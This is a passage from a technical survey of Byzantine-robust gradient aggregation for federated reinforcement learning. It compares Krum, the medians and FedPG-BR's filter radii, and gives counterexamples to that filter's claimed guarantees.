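The medoid's robustness depends on whether the server squares the distances. With squared distances, the totals are about 736 for $(3,\,1)$ and 700 for the Byzantine vector $(4.5,\,1)$, so the server picks the Byzantine vector. The sum of squared distances is smallest for the vector nearest the plain average, and $(20,\,-20)$ has pulled the average far from the honest group. Blanchard and colleagues describe this as collusion, in which one attacker sends an extreme vector to move the average and the other sends a vector close to where the average will land. They conclude that a distance-based choice of this kind tolerates only one Byzantine agent, but their argument uses squared distances.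 With plain distances, the medoid stays within a bounded distance of the honest vectors, by the same reasoning that establishes the geometric median's robustness.

Their own rule, Krum, still sums squared distances, but each vector's score includes only the distances to its $K-f-2$ nearest neighbours. An extreme vector then has no effect on the scores of the honest ones. Krum returns the vector with the lowest score. The server needs a value for $f$ but not for $\sigma$.

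Krum's original guarantee requires $K>2f+2$, which five vectors with two attackers do not satisfy. Each score then uses only one neighbour. The vectors $(2,\,1.8)$ and $(3,\,1)$ tie for the lowest score, and Krum returns whichever comes first in the list. If the two attackers had sent identical vectors, however extreme, each would have had a neighbour at distance zero, and Krum would have chosen one of them. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) warns against confusing the condition for running Krum with the condition for its guarantee. For example, if one of four clients is an attacker, the server can compute the scores, but the guarantee needs five clients.

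Later papers often count one more neighbour. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use $K-f-1$ neighbours besides the vector itself and prove that this version is robust whenever $f<K/2$. They present it as the same rule as the original, but the extra neighbour can change the result in a small group. With two neighbours per score, each vector in an identical pair far from the others gets a very large score, so in the example Krum returns $(2,\,1.8)$ without a tie.

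Even when Krum works, it uses one agent's estimate and discards the rest. Alistarh and colleagues point out that adding agents may then bring no speedup. For this reason, their algorithm and FedPG-BR use the vector median only as a point to measure distances from, and the server then averages the vectors it accepts. MultiKrum gets some of the same benefit by averaging the $m$ vectors with the lowest scores. With $m=K-f$ it resembles a filter, except that it always keeps the same number of vectors, however far away they are.

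Practitioners have long preferred MultiKrum to Krum, but no one had proved MultiKrum robust until Bareilles and colleagues did. They measure the worst-case ratio of the squared error to the honest vectors' mean squared distance from their mean. For three attackers among ten, their formulas put this ratio between 1.3 and 10.2 for Krum and between 3 and 7.8 for MultiKrum with $m=7$. No rule can get below 0.75. Because the ranges overlap, these bounds do not yet show that MultiKrum is better in the worst case, and the preference for it rests on experiments.

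### Whether the error grows with dimension

A policy network can have many thousands of parameters, so an aggregation rule whose error grew with the dimension $d$ would be a poor choice. Published results seem to conflict on which rules have this problem.

Alistarh and colleagues report that the method of Yin and colleagues needs more samples than theirs by a factor of $d$, largely because it uses the coordinate-wise median. Bolatov and colleagues find that the coordinate-wise median's error contains a factor of $\sqrt d$ that the geometric median's does not. In *Fixing by Mixing*, however, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove bounds that do not contain $d$ for the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and Krum.

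The last two results differ because they measure the spread of the honest vectors differently. Allouah and colleagues compare the squared error with the average squared distance of the honest vectors from their mean. A squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so bounds on each coordinate add up to a bound on the whole vector with the same constant. Bolatov and colleagues compare plain distances, which do not add up this way, and the conversion adds a factor of $\sqrt d$ to their bound.

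The $\sqrt d$ factor is a proven upper bound, but it is far too pessimistic for a small group. For $h$ honest agents, the root-mean-square distance of their vectors from the mean is at most $\sqrt h$ times the average distance. With seven honest agents, the result of Allouah and colleagues therefore limits the extra factor to about 2.6, apart from constants, whereas $\sqrt d$ is 100 for a policy with 10,000 parameters. If the honest vectors are all about equally far from their mean, the two distances are nearly equal and there is no extra factor.

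Some apparent dependence on dimension comes only from how $\sigma$ is defined. Blanchard and colleagues' original bound for Krum contains $\sqrt d\,\sigma$, but their $\sigma$ is the noise in one coordinate, so $\sqrt d\,\sigma$ is the typical length of the whole noise vector. The vector median's $3\sigma$ has no $d$ in it because FedPG-BR's $\sigma$ refers to the whole vector. If every parameter adds independent noise, that $\sigma$ also grows like $\sqrt d$.

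Attackers can exploit this growth. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes false vectors that are small in every coordinate but large overall. A shift of 0.01 in each of 10,000 coordinates has length 1 but may look like ordinary noise in any single coordinate. A rule based on whole-vector distances can detect such a shift if it is long compared with the honest noise, but not if the honest vectors are just as long and point in different directions.

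The table summarises the rules, with the results for the original five vectors.

| Rule | What it counts or minimises | Returns a received vector? | Needs σ? | Cost | Dimension in the error bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector median | vectors within $2\sigma$; more than half must be | yes | yes | about $2Kd$ by guessing; $K^2d$ for all candidates | none beyond σ itself | (2, 1.8) in FedPG-BR |
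| Coordinate-wise median | middle value of each entry | not usually | no | about $Kd$ | none for squared distances; up to $\sqrt d$ for plain ones | (3, 1) |
| Geometric median | total distance, over all points in space | not usually | no | about $Kd$ per approximation step | none | (3, 1) |
| Krum | squared distances to the nearest $K-f-2$ vectors | yes | no, but needs $f$ | $K^2(d+\log K)$ | none | (2, 1.8), after a tie |
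| Medoid | total distance, over received vectors | yes | no | $K^2d$ | none | (3, 1); (4.5, 1) if squared |

### How the rules stand today

The older rules are still widely used, often interchangeably. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, prove convergence for any aggregation rule whose output stays close enough to the true gradient in direction and length. They list Krum and both medians among the qualifying rules, and add that Krum's guarantee assumes that honest gradients are independent, unbiased estimates of one common gradient, as they are in FedPG-BR.

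None of the three rules is optimal. When few agents are Byzantine, a good rule should come close to the honest mean, but Allouah and colleagues show that the error bounds for the two medians and Krum do not shrink to zero as the number of attackers falls to zero. With one attacker among ten agents, Krum's worst-case ratio in the measure of Bareilles and colleagues is at least 0.8, while no rule can guarantee a ratio below 0.125. Averaging each vector with its nearest neighbours before applying the rule closes most of this gap.

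Krum looks worse when judged by how well it approximates the geometric median of the honest vectors. Because nobody knows which vectors are honest, some uncertainty about this median is unavoidable. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) prove in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* that Krum's error can be arbitrarily many times larger than that uncertainty. This does not contradict the other results, which compare Krum's error with the spread of the honest vectors.

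Rules that choose a single vector can also be unstable, since a small change in the inputs may make them choose a different one. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) considers replacing one honest client with another when no vector is longer than $C$. Krum's output and the coordinate-wise median can both move by $2C$, the greatest distance possible. With five clients, a plain average would move by at most $2C/5$. This matters for privacy because, to hide whether a particular client took part, the server has to add enough random noise to mask the largest possible change. FedPG-BR's reference vector can also move suddenly, but by at most $6\sigma$ if the noise assumption holds, since the old and new reference vectors both lie within $3\sigma$ of the same true gradient.

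## Setting the distance beyond which a gradient is rejected

The server measures how far each agent's estimate lies from the reference vector, rejects those beyond the filter radius, and averages the rest. A smaller radius forces attackers to stay closer to the honest estimates, but it may also exclude honest agents whose samples were unrepresentative. Fan and colleagues try a small radius first and fall back on a larger one.

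### The filter line by line

The server starts with the $K$ received vectors, the noise bound $\sigma$, the Byzantine fraction $\alpha$ and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The last of these is the risk the server accepts that some honest estimate lies unusually far from the true gradient. The narrow radius is

$$T=2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{V}{B}},\qquad V=2\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}.$$

The server then works through these steps:

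1. It finds the candidate set and picks the reference vector from it, with $T$ as the selection radius.
2. It accepts every agent whose vector lies within $T$ of the reference vector. Steps 1 and 2 are Rule 1.
3. If it has accepted at least $(1-\alpha)K$ agents, it goes straight to step 5.
4. Otherwise it discards the candidates, the reference vector and the accepted set, and repeats steps 1 and 2 with $2\sigma$ in place of $T$. This is Rule 2.
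5. It averages the accepted vectors with equal weights.

Step 2 tests all $K$ vectors again, so an agent can pass the filter without having been a candidate. The server counts the accepted agents only after Rule 1, so it averages all the vectors accepted under Rule 2, even if there are fewer than $(1-\alpha)K$.

In the five-vector example, the true gradient is $(2,\,1)$, $\sigma$ is 1, and the server has chosen $(2,\,1.8)$ as its reference vector using the selection radius $2\sigma=2$.

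| Vector | Sender | Distance from reference | Within 2? | Within 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.8) | honest | 0 | yes | yes |
| (3, 1) | honest | 1.28 | yes | yes |
| (1.5, 0.5) | honest | 1.39 | yes | yes |
| (4.5, 1) | Byzantine | 2.62 | no | yes |
| (20, −20) | Byzantine | 28.27 | no | no |

With a filter radius of 2, the server rejects both false vectors. The average of the other three is about $(2.17,\,1.1)$, which is 0.19 from the true gradient. With a radius of 4, the server also accepts the false vector $(4.5,\,1)$. The average becomes $(2.75,\,1.075)$ and the error rises to 0.75, still far below the plain average's error of 5.9.

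### Radii in three papers

The two papers behind FedPG-BR's filter would give a radius of 4 in this example. The noise bound is $\mathcal V$ in both papers and $\sigma$ in the table.

| Paper | Vectors compared | Selection radius | Filter radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alistarh and colleagues | single gradients | $2\sigma$ | $4\sigma$ |
| Khanduri and colleagues, first rule | batch averages | $T$ | $2T$ |
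| Khanduri and colleagues, fallback | batch averages | $2\sigma$ | $4\sigma$ |
| Fan and colleagues, Rule 1 | batch averages | $T$ | $T$ |
| Fan and colleagues, Rule 2 | batch averages | $2\sigma$ | $2\sigma$ |

A vector median can lie $3\sigma$ from the true gradient, and an honest vector can lie another $\sigma$ away on the opposite side. The older papers therefore reject gradients only beyond $4\sigma$, twice the selection radius, because a smaller threshold could exclude an honest vector. Fan and colleagues use $2\sigma$ because they claim, without proof, that their reference vector lies within $\sigma$ of the true gradient. If that claim is false, their filter may reject honest agents.

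The smaller radius keeps accepted false vectors closer to the true gradient. Under the fallback rule of Khanduri and colleagues, an accepted false vector can be up to $3\sigma+4\sigma=7\sigma$ from the true gradient. Fan and colleagues put the limit for their Rule 2 at $\sigma+2\sigma=3\sigma$. If the reference vector is only guaranteed to be within $3\sigma$ of the true gradient, the limit is $3\sigma+2\sigma=5\sigma$, which is still below $7\sigma$.

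### Where the narrow radius comes from

The radius in Rule 2 does not depend on how many trajectories each agent has averaged. It is the same for an average of 50 trajectories as for a single one, although the average usually has a much smaller error. Rule 1 uses an inequality that Iosif Pinelis proved in 1994 to reduce the radius as the batch size grows.

Let $X_1,\dots,X_N$ be random vectors, each no longer than $M$ and each with mean zero given the ones before it. For any probability $p$,

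$$\Pr\Big[\|X_1+\dots+X_N\|^2>2\ln(2/p)\,M^2N\Big]\le p .$$

The sum of the vectors could have length $MN$ if they all pointed the same way, but by the inequality its length is very unlikely to exceed a few times $M\sqrt N$. The narrow radius follows in three steps.

**One agent.** Let $X_i=g(\tau_i\mid\theta)-\nabla J(\theta)$ be the error of the agent's $i$-th trajectory. Its mean is zero because the estimator is unbiased, and its length is at most $\sigma$ by assumption. Setting $N=B$ and $M=\sigma$ and dividing the sum by $B$ gives

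$$\|\mu_k-\nabla J(\theta)\|\le\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/p)}{B}}$$

except with probability at most $p$.

The chance that at least one of $K$ agents exceeds this limit is at most $Kp$, by the union bound. Choosing $p=\delta/K$ makes this bound $\delta$ and turns $2\ln(2/p)$ into $2\ln(2K/\delta)$, which is $V$.

If every honest vector is within $\sigma\sqrt{V/B}$ of the true gradient, any two of them are within $2\sigma\sqrt{V/B}$ of each other, and the threshold $T$ equals this bound.

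The number of agents has little effect on $T$ because it enters through a logarithm. At $\delta=0.6$, going from ten agents to a thousand increases $T$ by about half. The batch size has a stronger effect, but to halve $T$, every agent must sample four times as many trajectories.

The inequality must hold for the worst possible distribution of errors, so it usually overstates the risk. The left-or-right example is a fair test because each episode's error is exactly $\sigma$ in one direction or the other. Suppose ten honest agents average 16 episodes each and $\delta$ is 0.6. An agent exceeds the limit of $0.66\sigma$ only if at least 14 of its 16 episodes go the same way, which happens about 0.4% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten exceeds it is therefore about 4%, compared with the formula's bound of 60%.

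### When the narrow radius is not narrow

$T$ is smaller than $2\sigma$ only if $B$ is larger than $V$. With fewer trajectories, Rule 1 uses the wider radius, so the fallback tightens the filter instead of loosening it when Rule 1 has already rejected too many agents.

Whether this happens depends on $\delta$. In their experiments Fan and colleagues set it to 0.6, but their convergence theorem requires $\delta\le 1/(5KB)$. For ten agents and 16 trajectories that means at most 0.00125, or 480 times less. The table gives $T$ for both choices on their three tasks, with ten agents and the middle of the range from which FedPG-BR draws its batch size each round. (LunarLander is a simulated spacecraft landing.)

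| Task | $\sigma$ used | $B$ | $T$ at $\delta=0.6$ | $T$ at $\delta=1/(5KB)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.06 | 16 | 1.32σ | 2.20σ |
| LunarLander | 0.07 | 32 | 0.94σ | 1.61σ |
| HalfCheetah | 0.9 | 48 | 0.76σ | 1.34σ |

With the theorem's $\delta$, Rule 1 would be looser than Rule 2 on CartPole. The theorem excludes this case with a second condition, $2K/\delta\le e^{B/2}$, which is equivalent to $V\le B$. For ten agents, the two conditions together require at least 20 trajectories. The CartPole batches ranged from 12 to 20, so only batches of 20 would qualify, and even then $T$ would be $1.99\sigma$.

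The theorem needs a small $\delta$ because in some rounds Rule 1 rejects an honest agent's gradient, and the average may then be off by several $\sigma$. In the proof by Khanduri and colleagues, which Fan and colleagues adapt, these rounds add a term proportional to $\delta\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error. The condition on $\delta$ keeps that term no larger than the one for ordinary honest noise, which is proportional to $\sigma^2/(KB)$. The proof also divides by $1-2\delta$, a lower bound on a probability, which is negative at $\delta=0.6$, so the theorem does not cover the settings of the experiments at any batch size.

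In practice, 0.6 is still a sensible choice. Honest agents break the limit much less often than $\delta$ implies, as the left-or-right example shows, and a tighter radius leaves attackers less room. But the evidence for using 0.6 has to come from experiments.

### Adding up gradients over many rounds

All the filters in the table of radii test each round separately, so they miss an agent that is slightly wrong in the same direction every time. Suppose an agent adds a fixed vector of length $0.5\sigma$ to each of its gradients. No single round exposes it, because honest errors can be twice as long. Over 100 rounds, however, the added vectors sum to $50\sigma$, while an honest agent's errors largely cancel and typically sum to $10\sigma$ or less. The total bias grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the total honest error grows only with its square root.

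The running sums of Alistarh and colleagues make use of this difference. Their server permanently removes a machine if the sum of its gradients so far lies farther from a vector median of all the sums than

$$4\sigma\sqrt{n\ln(16Kn/\delta)},$$

where $n$ is the planned number of rounds. The same distance serves as the selection radius. Pinelis' inequality supplies the formula here too. It suits the purpose because it lets each error depend on earlier ones, and in training the parameters at which the machines compute their gradients depend on all the gradients before.

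With ten machines, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.1$, the limit is about $1{,}630\sigma$. If we ignore noise, the machine with a bias of $0.5\sigma$ reaches it after about 3,260 rounds. A machine with a bias below $0.16\sigma$ would stay under the limit for the whole run, but it would do less damage in each round. The largest bias that can go unrejected for a whole run shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of rounds $n$ grows.

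An attacker could get around this test by pushing one way in some rounds and the opposite way in others, so that the pushes cancel in the sum but each comes when it does harm. Alistarh and colleagues therefore keep a second total for each machine, a single number:

$$\sum_t \nabla_t\cdot(x_t-x_1).$$

Here $\nabla_t$ is the gradient the machine sent in round $t$, and $x_t$ stands for the parameters in that round. In their analysis of convex problems, the harm a machine does is the sum over rounds of its error multiplied by $x_t-x^*$, the distance and direction from the optimum $x^*$. The server does not know $x^*$, but it can split $x_t-x^*$ into $x_t-x_1$ and $x_1-x^*$. It uses the new total to monitor the first part. The second part is the same in every round, so the vector sum already limits the harm from it.

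When a filter relies on sums over a whole run, an attacker can behave honestly for most of the run and then use up its entire allowed deviation at once. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this weakness in the earlier algorithm in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained an image classifier with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. For five consecutive passes through the training data, the Byzantine workers sent −5 times their true gradients. Their sums stayed within the limit, and when the attack came in the first half of training, the network's weights diverged within one pass.

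The replacement, SafeguardSGD, resets the sums at regular intervals, so an attacker cannot accumulate unused allowance for long. It keeps two sums, one over a short window and one over a long window (one and six passes over the data in the experiments). It also returns to a filter radius of twice the selection radius.

They tested it against an attack in which the Byzantine workers shift the average by a fraction of the honest standard deviation, which is hard to see in any one round. After 100 steps, honest workers' sums were 5.3 to 6.3 apart, and Byzantine sums were at least 12.5 from honest ones. The server had removed all four attackers by step 150, and the classifier reached about 92% accuracy. Krum, the geometric median and the other memoryless rules in the comparison stayed below 34%. Attackers who knew the thresholds escaped removal by reversing their gradients and scaling them to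 0.6 of their length, but accuracy fell only to about 89%.

FedPG-BR has no such protection. Khanduri and colleagues dropped the running sums and limited attackers through the batch size instead, and Fan and colleagues followed them. A bias well inside the filter radius can then persist throughout training, and the only way to reduce it is for every agent to sample more in every round. Running sums give a similar reduction without the extra sampling, because they use rounds that take place anyway.

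They should work for policy gradients too, since an honest agent's errors have mean zero whatever policy the server broadcasts. But the server would have to identify each agent from one round to the next, and an attacker that could rejoin under a new name would clear its record. A permanent ban would also exclude agents whose faults were temporary. Allen-Zhu and colleagues deal with this by readmitting every agent at the end of each long window.

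### When σ is wrong

Every radius in FedPG-BR is proportional to $\sigma$. Setting $\sigma$ to half its proper value narrows $T$ as much as quadrupling the batch size would, but does not bring the honest vectors closer together.

If $\sigma$ is much too low, no vector has a majority nearby and the candidate set is empty. If this happens under Rule 1, the server can still try Rule 2. If Rule 2 finds no candidates either, the published pseudocode doesn't cover the case, and the implementer has to decide whether to skip the round or widen the radius again.

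A value that is only slightly too low can do more harm, because the filter still appears to work. In the five-vector example, suppose the server uses $\sigma=0.775$, so that Rule 2's radius is 1.55. The only candidates are $(2,\,1.8)$ and $(3,\,1)$, which are equally far from their mean. If the server chooses $(3,\,1)$, it accepts $(2,\,1.8)$, $(3,\,1)$ and the Byzantine $(4.5,\,1)$, and rejects the honest $(1.5,\,0.5)$. The average is then 1.2 from the true gradient, compared with 0.75 for a radius of 4. Counting the accepted agents would not reveal the problem, since three out of five is the expected number when $\alpha=0.4$.

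Raising $\sigma$ too far weakens the filter gradually. At $\sigma=2$ the server in the example accepts everything except $(20,\,-20)$, and the error is 0.75. At a large enough $\sigma$ the server accepts every vector and computes a plain average.

With 16 trajectories, two honest estimates typically differ by at most about $0.35\sigma$, well below $T$, which is $1.32\sigma$ at $\delta=0.6$. Underestimating $\sigma$ by a factor of two or even three may therefore cause little trouble, which helps to explain how rough estimates can work. Attackers can also exploit this gap. If three of ten agents all sit $1.32\sigma$ from the true gradient on the same side and pass the filter, they move the average by $0.4\sigma$, whereas the random error in the average of seven honest agents is at most about $0.1\sigma$.

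Fan and colleagues don't describe a procedure for estimating $\sigma$. They say in a footnote that the server can estimate it, and their list of settings gives one value per task, labeled "Estimated by server". The server could sample trajectories from its own copy of the environment using the broadcast policy, compute a gradient estimate from each, and record the largest distance between any estimate and their mean. It would have to repeat this during training, because the noise changes as the policy does. *When to Intervene?* (2026), which implements FedPG-BR to study attacks, instead presets the noise scale at 0.07.

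*Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy* (2026), a paper on deploying services in low-altitude airspace, presents Dynamic Threshold Byzantine Filtering, whose main idea is a noise bound that changes over time. The method keeps FedPG-BR's two stages, including the choice of the candidate nearest to the mean, but gives each training epoch its own bound and computes both radii from it. The stated reason is that its policy draws actions from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces shares that add up to one, whereas a Gaussian policy would allow a fixed bound. But the noise of a Gaussian policy can also grow during training, so a changing bound would be useful there too.

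SafeguardSGD's implementation computes the threshold from the received vectors. For each worker's sum, the server finds the smallest distance within which a majority of the workers' sums lie. It uses the sum with the shortest such distance as the reference and rejects any sum farther from it than 1.5 times that distance. For the five vectors, with three as the majority, the reference is $(2,\,1.8)$ and the distance is 1.39. The filter radius is then 2.09, which excludes both Byzantine vectors without requiring a value for $\sigma$.

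Attackers cannot inflate such a threshold much, because honest workers are a majority and their spread limits the distance. But attackers can shrink it by submitting vectors close to one honest vector, which makes the other honest vectors look like outliers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prevent very small thresholds by having the server treat any distance below 5 as 5. They chose that number to suit the size of the gradients at the start of their training task, so using the method on another task would again require judging how large the gradients are.

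## Whether every honest agent survives the filter

Every honest agent survives the filter if all honest vectors obey the noise bound and the filter radius is twice the selection radius, as in the two older papers. Fan and colleagues make the two radii equal and claim that every honest agent still survives. Their proof has a gap, and an example with four agents shows that the claim is false.

### Why 4σ is safe

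Write $g$ for the true gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$. An honest vector $h$ lies within $\sigma$ of $g$, and any vector median $v$ lies within $3\sigma$ of it, so

$$\|h-v\|\le\|h-g\|+\|g-v\|\le\sigma+3\sigma=4\sigma .$$

A filter radius of $4\sigma$ therefore keeps every honest agent, whichever vector median the server uses as its reference. Accepted vectors then lie within $7\sigma$ of the true gradient.

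Neither number can be lowered if the server may pick any vector median. Suppose the policy has one parameter, the true gradient is 0 and $\sigma=1$. Three honest agents send −1, 1 and 1, and two Byzantine agents send 3 and 7. The vector 3 qualifies as a vector median because three of the five vectors (1, 1 and itself) are within distance 2 of it. The honest −1 and the false 7 are both exactly 4 away from it, so if the server picks 3, a filtering radius of 3.9 would exclude both.

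The same proof works for the narrow radius $T$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all honest batch averages lie within $T/2$ of the true gradient. Every vector median is then within $3T/2$ of the true gradient, and therefore within $2T$ of every honest batch average.

### What FedPG-BR promises at 2σ

Fan and colleagues make two claims about Rule 2, which selects and filters at $2\sigma$. Claim D.1 is that the accepted set includes every honest agent in every round. Claim D.2 is that every accepted vector, honest or not, lies within $3\sigma$ of the true gradient. If both were true, halving the older filter radius would restrict attackers more tightly without excluding any honest agents.

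The argument runs as follows:

1. The candidates' mean lies within $(1+2\alpha)\sigma$ of the true gradient.
2. The candidate nearest to that mean lies within $\sigma$ of the true gradient.
3. Every honest vector is then within $2\sigma$ of this candidate, and every accepted vector is within $3\sigma$ of the true gradient.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1. Fan and colleagues say that it follows from how the server selects the reference vector, but give no further reason. An honest candidate is at most $(2+2\alpha)\sigma$ from the mean, so the candidate nearest the mean, which the server selects, is also within that distance. This only places the reference vector within $(3+4\alpha)\sigma$ of the true gradient, which is a weaker bound than the $3\sigma$ that holds for any vector median.

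The step holds for three agents, one of them Byzantine, because the candidate nearest to the mean is then either honest or close to the honest ones. If the Byzantine vector is nearest, a short calculation shows that it is no farther from either honest vector than the honest vectors are from each other, which is at most $2\sigma$. In larger groups, however, the honest vectors can surround the mean without any of them being near it, and a Byzantine vector can then be the closest even though most candidates are honest.

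### A counterexample with nine agents

Let the true gradient be $(0,0)$ and $\sigma=1$. Five agents are honest and four are Byzantine, so $\alpha=4/9$. To be a candidate, a vector must have at least five of the nine vectors, including itself, within distance 2.

| Vector | Sender | Vectors within 2 | Distance from candidates' mean | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | one honest agent | 5 | 1.556 | 2.5 |
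| (0, 1) | two honest agents | 9 | 1.144 | 1.803 |
| (0, −1) | two honest agents | 9 | 1.144 | 1.803 |
| (1.5, 0) | four Byzantine agents | 8 | 0.944 | 0 |

All nine vectors qualify. Their mean is $(0.556,\,0)$, and the nearest candidate is the Byzantine $(1.5,\,0)$, which becomes the reference vector. It lies $1.5\sigma$ from the true gradient, but step 2 requires it to be within $\sigma$. The honest vector $(-1,\,0)$ is 2.5 away from the reference vector, so the server rejects an honest agent, contrary to Claim D.1. The average of the eight accepted vectors is $(0.75,\,0)$. Without the filter, the average would have been $(0.556,\,0)$, which is closer to the true gradient.

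If all five honest vectors are shortened to length 0.9, the server still picks $(1.5,\,0)$ and rejects the honest vector on the far side, so the example does not depend on a tie or on honest agents being exactly at the noise bound.

A small change breaks Claim D.2 as well. Suppose one of the four Byzantine agents sends $(3.4,\,0)$ instead. Only four vectors lie within 2 of it, so it is not a candidate. The mean of the eight remaining candidates is $(0.4375,\,0)$. The candidate nearest this mean is again $(1.5,\,0)$, at distance 1.06, compared with 1.09 for the honest vectors $(0,\,\pm1)$. The server accepts $(3.4,\,0)$ because it is 1.9 from this reference vector, although it lies $3.4\sigma$ from the true gradient, which is still within the guaranteed limit of $5\sigma$.

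The server can reject an honest agent even when only a quarter of the agents are Byzantine. Suppose three honest agents send $(-1,\,0)$, $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $(0.6,\,-0.8)$, and one Byzantine agent sends $(1.1,\,0)$. All four vectors qualify, and their mean is $(0.325,\,0)$. The Byzantine vector is 0.775 from the mean and the closest honest vectors are 0.846 from it, so the Byzantine vector becomes the reference. The honest vector $(-1,\,0)$ is 2.1 from the reference, so the server rejects it.

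Fan and colleagues note in a later version of their paper that a step in the convergence proof differs from the one in the conference proceedings and adds a constant factor to the main theorem. But that version still contains Claims D.1 and D.2 with the same proof.

### What the head count can detect

Fan and colleagues describe Rule 2 as a backup for rounds in which Rule 1 fails to include every honest agent. But the server decides whether to use it only by counting the accepted agents, and a high count doesn't guarantee that every honest agent passed, because an accepted Byzantine agent can take the place of a rejected honest one. In the nine-agent example, the server needs five agents and accepts eight. In the four-agent example, it needs three and accepts three, one of which is the attacker. If the same arrangements occurred under Rule 1, scaled to its radius, the server would keep the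 result and never try Rule 2.

The count of accepted agents is even less informative in FedPG-BR than it would be with a wider filter. More than half of all vectors lie within the selection radius of the reference vector, and the server accepts them all because the filter uses the same radius. With ten agents and $\alpha=0.4$, the server needs six acceptances and always gets them if it finds a candidate for the reference vector. With $\alpha=0.3$ it needs seven, so the check fails only if the server accepts exactly six agents or finds no candidate.

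Khanduri and colleagues rely less on the number of accepted agents, since their convergence proof separately accounts for rounds in which an honest agent is missing. In Claim D.1, Fan and colleagues use "i.e." to equate the statement that all honest estimates are included with the statement that the accepted set has at least $(1-\alpha)K$ members. The first statement implies the second, but the nine-agent example satisfies only the second.

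### How likely is a rejection?

Claim D.1 is supposed to hold in every round, so one counterexample refutes it. The guarantee for Rule 1 is weaker, since it only has to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. In Claim D.3, Fan and colleagues correctly prove that, with at least this probability, every honest vector lies within $T/2$ of the true gradient. They then conclude that Rule 1 accepts every honest agent with at least the same probability, but this conclusion relies on the faulty step.

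If every distance in the nine-agent example is multiplied by $T/(2\sigma)$, all honest vectors lie within $T/2$ of the true gradient and Rule 1 still rejects one. The deduction is therefore invalid, but this example alone doesn't refute its conclusion, because honest batch averages rarely lie so far from the true gradient. In the left-or-right example, an average of 16 episodes reaches the full distance $\sigma$ only if all 16 go the same way, which happens about once in 33,000 batches. Even a distance of $T/2$ is unusual.

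Attackers who know the honest vectors don't have to wait for such a round. Suppose again that there are nine agents, four of them Byzantine, with 16 trajectories each and $\delta=0.6$, the value used in the experiments. The narrow radius is then $1.304\sigma$. Suppose also that each trajectory's error has length $\sigma$ and that errors from different trajectories are at right angles. This is roughly true if the policy has a separate parameter for each of many starting states and trajectories rarely share a starting state. By Pythagoras' theorem, each honest average then lies $\sigma/\sqrt{16}=0.25\sigma$ from the true gradient, and its error is at right angles to the other honest averages' errors.

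The attackers choose an honest agent to exclude and place their vectors on the opposite side of the true gradient from that agent's vector. One attacker sends a vector at distance $1.06\sigma$, and the other three send vectors at $1.27\sigma$.

| Vector | Distance from candidates' mean | Distance from reference | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| targeted honest agent | 0.77σ | 1.31σ | no |
| four other honest agents | 0.56σ | 1.09σ | yes |
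| one Byzantine agent | 0.55σ | 0 | yes |
| three Byzantine agents | 0.76σ | 0.21σ | yes |

All nine vectors are candidates. The three outer Byzantine vectors shift the mean towards the fourth Byzantine vector, which becomes the reference vector by a small margin. The server then rejects the targeted agent and accepts the other eight.

The honest vectors here are typical, so the attackers can repeat this in practically every round. The guarantee for Rule 1, that all honest agents survive in at least 40% of rounds, is therefore false in this setting, though the attackers need precise knowledge of the honest vectors to exploit this failure.

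With three attackers among ten, as in the experiments, the same kind of noise is harmless. Let $x$ be the distance between a Byzantine reference vector and the mean of the honest vectors, in units of $\sigma$. To be chosen, the reference vector must be at least as close to the candidates' mean as the honest vectors are on average. Byzantine candidates can be at most 1.56 from the honest mean, since each needs an honest vector within $T=1.324$ and honest vectors are 0.23 from their own mean. Together these facts give

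$$0.8x^2-0.62x\le0.054,$$

so $x$ is at most 0.86. Every honest vector is then within $0.86+0.23=1.09$ of the reference vector, well inside the narrow radius. Under this noise model, no choice of three Byzantine vectors can make Rule 1 reject an honest agent. Tests with three attackers in ten were therefore unlikely to reveal the error in the proof.

Losing one honest estimate also does limited damage by itself. In the attack on nine agents, the average along the attackers' direction is off by $0.51\sigma$ if the server accepts everyone and by $0.61\sigma$ if it rejects the targeted agent. Most of the error comes from the false vectors that pass the filter. The rejection increases the error because the attackers target the honest agent whose error would have offset theirs the most.

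### Repairing the filter

The simplest repair is to restore the older ratio between the radii. Rule 1 would select at $T$ and filter at $2T$, and Rule 2 would select at $2\sigma$ and filter at $4\sigma$. The proof for $4\sigma$ then applies to Rule 2 without exception and to Rule 1 with probability at least $1-\delta$. It holds for any vector median the server uses, so FedPG-BR can keep its method of choosing one. However, an accepted false vector may lie up to $7\sigma$ from the true gradient under Rule 2, which worsens the convergence bound.

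A much smaller increase would not be enough. Suppose that, of 33 agents, 16 are Byzantine and send $(2.7,\,0)$. Of the honest agents, one sends $(-1,\,0)$, eight send $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and eight send $(0.8,\,-0.6)$. The true gradient is again zero and $\sigma=1$. All the vectors qualify, and their mean is $(1.667,\,0)$. The Byzantine vectors are 1.033 from the mean and the closest honest ones are 1.054 from it, so the server chooses $(2.7,\,0)$ as its reference. The honest vector $(-1,\,0)$ is then 3.7 from the reference. With more agents and a Byzantine fraction closer to one half, similar arrangements bring this distance arbitrarily close to 4.

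The server can avoid much of the extra width by measuring distances from the candidates' mean itself instead of from the nearest candidate. Step 1 of the argument by Fan and colleagues correctly places that mean within $(1+2\alpha)\sigma$ of the true gradient. Every honest vector is therefore within

$$\sigma+(1+2\alpha)\sigma=(2+2\alpha)\sigma$$

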